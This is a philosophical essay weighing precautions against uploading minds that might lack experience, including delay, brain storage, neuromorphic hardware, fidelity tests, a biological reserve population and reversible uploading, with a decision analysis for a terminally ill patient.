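A few years later the philosopher Nicholas Agar argued that people should refuse to upload because Searle might be right about machines. If Searle is right, an upload has no mind and the person who uploaded is dead. Agar grants that Searle's argument is controversial, but claims that any chance of this outcome makes uploading irrational. In *Searle's Wager*, Levy compares this to Pascal's wager on the existence of God and objects that Agar's rule would also rule out ordinary actions that carry some risk of death, such as crossing a road.

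Levy also thinks Agar underestimates the benefits of uploading, according to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014). Agar expects medicine to greatly extend biological lives by the time anyone can upload, so people who refuse would not give up much. He argues against scanning and copying, and IEET notes that he expects artificial brain parts to be available as an alternative.

Healthy people may have a good reason to wait even if Agar's rule is too strict. Let B be the years of biological life someone has left, U the years their upload would last, and p the probability that uploads feel nothing. Uploading today gives an expected (1 − p)U years of experience. Living out a biological life and then uploading gives B + (1 − p)U, which is more. The main risk of waiting is dying in a way that destroys the brain. If the chance of that is d, waiting is better when

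B > d(1 − p)U

A person with 40 years left might face a 5 percent chance of such a death and even odds that uploads feel nothing. Waiting gains this person 40 expected years, but loses 25 if the upload would last 1,000 years and 250 if it would last 10,000. So people who expect uploaded life to last an extremely long time have the most reason to upload while healthy.

People who are dying do not have this reason to wait. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar accepts that it can be right to risk death to avoid a greater risk of death, as when someone jumps from an out-of-control car speeding towards a cliff.

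### Going slowly, or storing the brain

In an essay that first appeared in 2010 as part of a longer paper, Chalmers calls gradual uploading "certainly the safest method". He would happily choose it over continuing in an increasingly slow biological body. He expects a good upload to have experience, but he hesitates about destructive uploading because he is unsure whether the upload would be the same person.

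Going slowly does not by itself preserve experience. If biological naturalism is true, gradual uploading ends experience over months or years instead of all at once. If IIT is true, experience may survive when suitable chips replace the neurons, but not when software on an outside computer replaces them. One advantage of the gradual method under every theory is that people can stop if scientists change their minds. Someone who has replaced a tenth of their brain still has the rest.

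Because gradual uploading may not arrive in his lifetime, Chalmers considers cooling the brain shortly after death and storing it until someone can revive it or upload from it. Nobody knows whether this preserves enough information, and much may be lost in dying. If doctors did revive the brain, he thinks the person would survive as if waking from a long coma, and could then upload gradually. He advises people who arrange this now to leave instructions about what to do with their brains.

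Storage has the great advantage of leaving the choice of method open, but it matters how technicians preserve the brain. The chemical fixation that Zanichelli and colleagues describe preserves structure well enough to be studied under a microscope, but it bonds proteins together, which would make the tissue much harder to revive. Someone who thinks experience requires living cells should be wary of a method that preserves the brain only for scanning.

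### Treating emulations as if they might feel

Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, has concentrated on the opposite mistake of hurting emulations that do feel. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* describes a talk in which he discusses replacing laboratory animals with emulations. Since we cannot know whether a virtual mouse suffers, he thinks we should avoid harming it unnecessarily.

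He extended this to humans in a 2014 paper on the ethics of brain emulation. BioEdge quotes his argument that if we may not let a biological person die in some condition, we may not switch off an emulation in the same condition. Researchers whose early attempts went wrong could end up responsible for many emulation "patients" that need a lot of computing power and do nothing to improve the technology.

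Treating every emulation as though it might feel is sensible once emulations exist, but it gives nobody a reason to replace humans with them. A cautious society could follow this advice and still refuse to let emulations become humanity's only survivors. Both policies avoid the worse mistake, which is mistreating emulations that feel in the first case and ending experience in the second.

The two policies could conflict, though. If caution leads a society to give emulations full political rights, the emulations could outvote biological humans on whether to protect a biological population, and they would sincerely regard that protection as an insult.

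### Watanabe's machine hemisphere

Masataka Watanabe, a neuroscientist at the University of Tokyo, wants people to use their own brains to check whether a machine has experience. His idea comes from patients whose surgeons cut the fibres between the two halves of the brain, usually to treat epilepsy. Roger Sperry's studies of these patients suggested that each half had its own stream of consciousness. Each half also handles the opposite side of what a person sees.

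*Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis* (Watanabe, 2014) proposed joining a living brain hemisphere to an artificial one and testing whether the subject has experience in the machine's half of the visual field. The artificial hemisphere would need the connections that a living one has. *Creating Conscious Machines* (Watanabe, 2024) describes this as "seeing for ourselves".

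The test is also part of his plan for uploading, described in *Rethinking our consciousness* (Research Features, 2022). Engineers would first use scans of dead brain tissue to build a simulated network wired like a human brain. They would train it, perhaps by showing it a lifetime of video, until it worked like a generic human mind without any particular person's memories. Surgeons would then cut the fibres between the patient's hemispheres and insert a chip with electrodes on both sides. A coating of biological tissue would help the cut fibres grow onto the chip, which would link each living hemisphere to a machine counterpart.

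Next the patient recalls events from their life, some spontaneously and some when prompted by electrodes. Because the living and machine hemispheres work together, the machine recalls the same events and stores them. When it has enough memories, the living hemispheres shut down and engineers join the two machine halves. Watanabe thought the hardware might be ready in about a decade if the interface progressed enough, but expected tuning the network to be much harder.

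This improves on replacing bits of the brain at random, because an entire living hemisphere remains as a witness. But that hemisphere knows about the machine only from the signals that arrive through the fibres. If they match the signals a living hemisphere would send, the patient says they can see the whole room, so the test has the same weakness as Schneider's Chip Test. A successful result would show that the machine communicates properly with a brain.

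Watanabe hopes such experiments will establish a natural law linking neural activity to experience, much as physicists accept that the speed of light is constant. The comparison overstates what the experiments can establish. Physicists would observe something different if a rival law were true, but in Watanabe's experiment all three theories predict the same report.

His order of events is still a useful precaution. The living hemispheres shut down last, so until then the patient has a living brain and might be able to turn back. The last step is troubling even if the machine is conscious. According to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, a similar procedure results in three separate conscious entities once the artificial hemispheres have been joined, including one for each living hemisphere. If that is right, shutting down the living hemispheres ends two conscious beings.

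### Choosing different hardware

Under IIT, a much simpler precaution would be to run the emulation on neuromorphic hardware, which Tononi and Koch accept could support experience. Functionalists lose nothing by agreeing to this, as long as the emulation is equally faithful and the hardware is affordable.

Seth also treats neuromorphic computing as a step away from purely digital computation. He says that as machines become more like brains, the question becomes how brain-like a system must be to have a better chance of being conscious. But a chip that copies the timing of nerve impulses would still have no metabolism to maintain, so he could doubt that it was alive in the relevant sense.

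Big Think, which interviewed Koch about his book *Then I Am Myself the World*, reports that he is "deeply skeptical" of uploading. SelfAwarePatterns' *Michael Graziano on mind uploading* (2019) argues that even if Koch is right about ordinary computers, neuromorphic hardware may eventually make uploading possible. It adds that engineers might need neuromorphic hardware anyway, because conventional computers may never be powerful enough to simulate a human brain.

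The 2025 report on brain emulation provides some support for this. Zanichelli and colleagues find that the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains are now memory and the speed at which processors exchange data, rather than raw processing power. Hardware that stores each neuron's state next to the circuit that uses it could ease both limits, and might save energy. Competition could therefore push engineers towards hardware that could support consciousness according to IIT.

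But neuromorphic emulations may be harder to copy and move. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, warn that an emulation built for one company's chips could be unable to move to another provider's. An employer who wants to make a thousand copies a day would also prefer a program that runs on any server.

A law requiring "neuromorphic" chips would not be enough either, because some chips called neuromorphic use one circuit to update many simulated neurons in turn. To guard against the possibility that IIT is true, regulators would have to require a separate circuit for each neuron, with physical connections between the circuits. Inspectors could check this from the chip's design without calculating Φ, although a chip might pass and still be poorly integrated.

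### Waiting for better theories

In *Artificial You*, Schneider advises against replacing our brains until we have better theories of consciousness and better tests for it. For the reasons in the previous section, we cannot use her own tests to decide when to stop waiting. New tests may not help much either. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the neuroscientist Caitlin Lienkaemper says that no existing theory gives us reason to trust a measurement of consciousness. Even if one did, its predictions for human brains might not hold for machines. A temporary ban could become permanent if there is no agreed condition for ending it.

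In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) also argue for delay, but they do so because they fear that emulations would feel. They imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To make her safe, the company repeatedly erases her memory and tricks her into believing she has escaped. It finds that she does many office tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday, so it keeps returning her to that state. Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should not create such beings until they have solved the ethical problems.

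Delay therefore protects against both mistakes. It prevents people from mistreating emulations if emulations can feel, and from replacing themselves with emulations if emulations cannot. None of the other proposals protects against both on its own.

It is also very hard to maintain. Bradley and Saad point out that creating the first emulation would take far more computing than running another copy, so its owners would have a strong incentive to sell copies immediately. In the McGovern article, the neuroscientist Ila Fiete says that people cannot be stopped from pursuing an idea once they have it, though she hopes they can build guardrails around the pursuit.

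### What supporters of emulation propose now

The *Ethics Framework* of the Carboncopies Foundation, an American charity that promotes whole brain emulation, says that society must settle questions about identity and moral status "before, not after, the technology matures". The charity's December 2025 newsletter, *Carboncopies Connect*, says that a medical emulation should not turn out to be a philosophical zombie, which would behave like a person without experiencing anything.

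The newsletter then argues that a faithful emulation could not be one. It relies on a model of consciousness that Randal Koene, who leads much of the charity's scientific work, presented to its journal club. According to Koene, a first-person point of view arises in any system that has a consciously accessible model of the world, a model of itself within that world, and a habit of relating everything else to itself. He starts from the premise that we never have access to pure experience, only to reports of it, including the brain's reports to itself.

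This does not remove the worry, because the first condition already requires conscious access, which is part of what needs explaining. If the word "conscious" were dropped, an emulation would meet all the conditions whether or not it felt anything. The model may explain why any such system would describe itself as having a point of view, but the newsletter admits that the model does not explain the particular character of experiences.

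In *From Structure to Self*, Koene (2025) is more open about what the project assumes. According to the abstract, whether an emulation ensures survival depends on choices in the philosophy of mind, and the usual assumptions are broadly functionalist. People considering the procedure should hear this before they consent.

Linssen and Koene, who both work at Carboncopies, propose a more practical safeguard. They want laws that set a minimum standard of fidelity, and many tests to check it. The tests would cover patterns of neural firing, memory, language, planning, manual skill and recall of personal events. Technicians would give them soon after uploading, before a new way of life had changed the person. The emulation should match the original's weaknesses too, so someone with dyslexia should still have it.

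Linssen and Koene set the debate over consciousness aside, and they consider even a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient for judging fidelity. This should concern functionalists too, because some processes, such as cell metabolism and local blood flow, might have effects that are very hard to detect in behaviour. A company that competes on price would be tempted to leave them out. If the organisation that produces experience includes such details, an emulation could pass every test and still lack part of that organisation.

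Zanichelli and colleagues also call for common standards, with tests of how an emulation behaves in a body and responds to controlled disturbances. They propose perfecting emulations of worms, fish and flies before attempting mammals. Their technical report offers no ethical advice. Meeting these standards would not reassure Seth, who doubts that computation is sufficient for consciousness.

### Keeping some people biological, and keeping a way back

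Shulman and Bostrom propose reserving a small share of resources for humans. One inference from their argument is that this reserve could also serve as insurance, keeping some experience in the world if the digital minds turned out to have none.

Keeping a biological population would protect human experience whichever theory of consciousness is true, though it would not help people who have already uploaded. The population would need to be large enough to sustain itself and to own land and energy that emulations could not easily take. Its members would also need a reason to stay biological while their uploaded relatives told them how good their new lives were. Religious communities with many children may be better at maintaining such a population than any government programme.

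One could also try to make uploading reversible, for instance by using a nondestructive method and keeping the original in storage while the emulation lives the person's life. This too is an inference, partly from the order of steps in Watanabe's plan. However, an emulation without experience would see no reason to go back. Returning to a living brain also wouldn't reveal whether anything had been missing, because the person would remember the uploaded years as vivid.

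A contract could set a return date, but someone else would have to enforce it against the emulation's wishes. If emulations feel, forcing one back might amount to ending a life. Reversibility would be most useful if a new theory persuaded people that uploading had been a mistake, and biological humans would be more likely than emulations to act on it.

### How the precautions compare

People can die because uploading is delayed. About 60 million people die each year, so a ten-year worldwide ban would cover some 600 million deaths. If all of them would otherwise have uploaded successfully and survived as themselves, and there is an even chance that uploads feel, the ban would deprive an expected 300 million people of a longer life. If uploads feel nothing, the dying lose no experience because of the ban.

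Banning uploading only for healthy people would be much less burdensome. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Ray Kurzweil and uploading* notes that cryonics organisations do not accept suicides, and expects uploading to be either nondestructive or available only after death. But such a rule would not keep humanity biological for long if people had few children and nearly everyone uploaded at the end of life, so a lasting biological population would also be needed.

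In the table, a precaution works if it prevents the loss of experience, except where the entry mentions mistreatment.

| Precaution | If biological naturalism is true | If IIT is true | If functionalism is true | Under competition | Cost to the dying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and global coordination | Only if they discourage uploading | Only if they favour the right hardware | Yes, if officials know what ends experience | Needs nearly every country | None, unless they block uploading |
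| Uploading only near death | Saves each person's biological years | Same | Little to prevent | Weak, since early uploaders gain an advantage | Small |
| Gradual uploading | No, but people can stop partway | Only with suitable chips | Yes, like any faithful method | Weak if scanning is cheaper | High until it exists |
| Treating emulations as if they feel | No | No | Prevents mistreatment | Weak, since it raises costs | None |
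| Machine-hemisphere test | No | No | Checks fidelity | Weak, since it is slow | High if compulsory |
| Neuromorphic hardware | Not unless it is alive | Yes, if well integrated | Little to prevent | Could go either way | Depends on when it arrives |
| Waiting for better theories | Yes, while it lasts | Yes, while it lasts | Prevents mistreatment | Weak | High |
| Fidelity standards | No | No | Yes, if they cover the right details | Fairly good, since customers want them | Small |
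| Preserving brains | Only if doctors can revive them | Yes, with suitable hardware later | Yes | Needs secure long-term funding | Lower than waiting without it |
| A biological population | Yes, for humanity | Yes, for humanity | Little to prevent | Needs lasting protection | None |
| Reversible uploading | Only if someone enforces the return | Same | Little to prevent | Weak, since originals cost money to keep | High until it exists |

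No single precaution is adequate, but some of them work well together. Dying people lose less by waiting if their brains are preserved, and if some people remain biological, they will have a reason to fund the storage and keep studying whether uploads are conscious. Requiring neuromorphic hardware adds protection in case integrated information theory (IIT) is true. All of these precautions are compatible with treating existing emulations kindly.

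### A patient with months to live

Suppose a woman with a terminal illness has a few months left. A clinic offers either to slice and scan her brain now and run the emulation on an ordinary server, or to store her brain intact. She wants to keep having experiences, and she sets aside the question of whether an upload would be her.

Let f, i and b be her probabilities for functionalism, IIT and biological naturalism, and suppose for simplicity that they add up to 1. The clinic's emulations work 90 percent of the time, so uploading gives her a 0.9f chance of further experience. If she chooses storage, suppose there is a 30 percent chance that her brain survives and someone later uploads her to suitable hardware. This would help if functionalism or IIT is true. If biological naturalism is true, doctors would have to revive the tissue, and she gives that a 5 percent chance. Storage therefore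 offers

0.3(f + i) + 0.05b

These figures are guesses, but they show how the decision depends on how likely she thinks each theory is. If she thinks functionalism is 50 percent likely, IIT 20 percent and biological naturalism 30 percent, uploading gives her a 45 percent chance of success and storage 22.5 percent. If her probabilities are 10, 40 and 50 percent, uploading gives her 9 percent and storage 17.5 percent. In the second case she should choose storage, even though it will probably fail.

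The clinic can improve the first option by keeping the scan. If IIT later becomes generally accepted, engineers could load the same data onto neuromorphic hardware. If that has a 30 percent chance of happening, uploading is worth 0.9f + 0.3i. With her more sceptical probabilities, the total is now 21 percent, which is better than storage. However, her brain can no longer be revived after slicing, and the tissue can't be rescanned if the first scan missed something important.

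One proposed precaution is for a person who plans to upload to leave written instructions and money for moving the emulation to better hardware if the evidence about which hardware supports experience changes. The emulation will remember agreeing to this, but it will also feel, or at least say, that it is fine where it is, and it may want to cancel the move. The person needs to decide before the procedure whether to allow the emulation to cancel.

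Someone who worries about how her emulation will live has more reason to choose storage. Linssen and Koene suggest that emulated people should legally own the hardware that runs them, which would protect her from another owner who could switch her off. Without that protection, she might have a long uploaded life that she would not have wanted.

A dying woman considering uploading has to decide when to do it. If she waits for a natural death, her brain may be damaged before technicians reach it. If she uploads early, she loses weeks that she would certainly experience, though this is a small loss if she would spend them mostly in pain or sedated. Her healthy husband would lose decades, so he should not follow her just because her emulation wakes up and says it feels wonderful.
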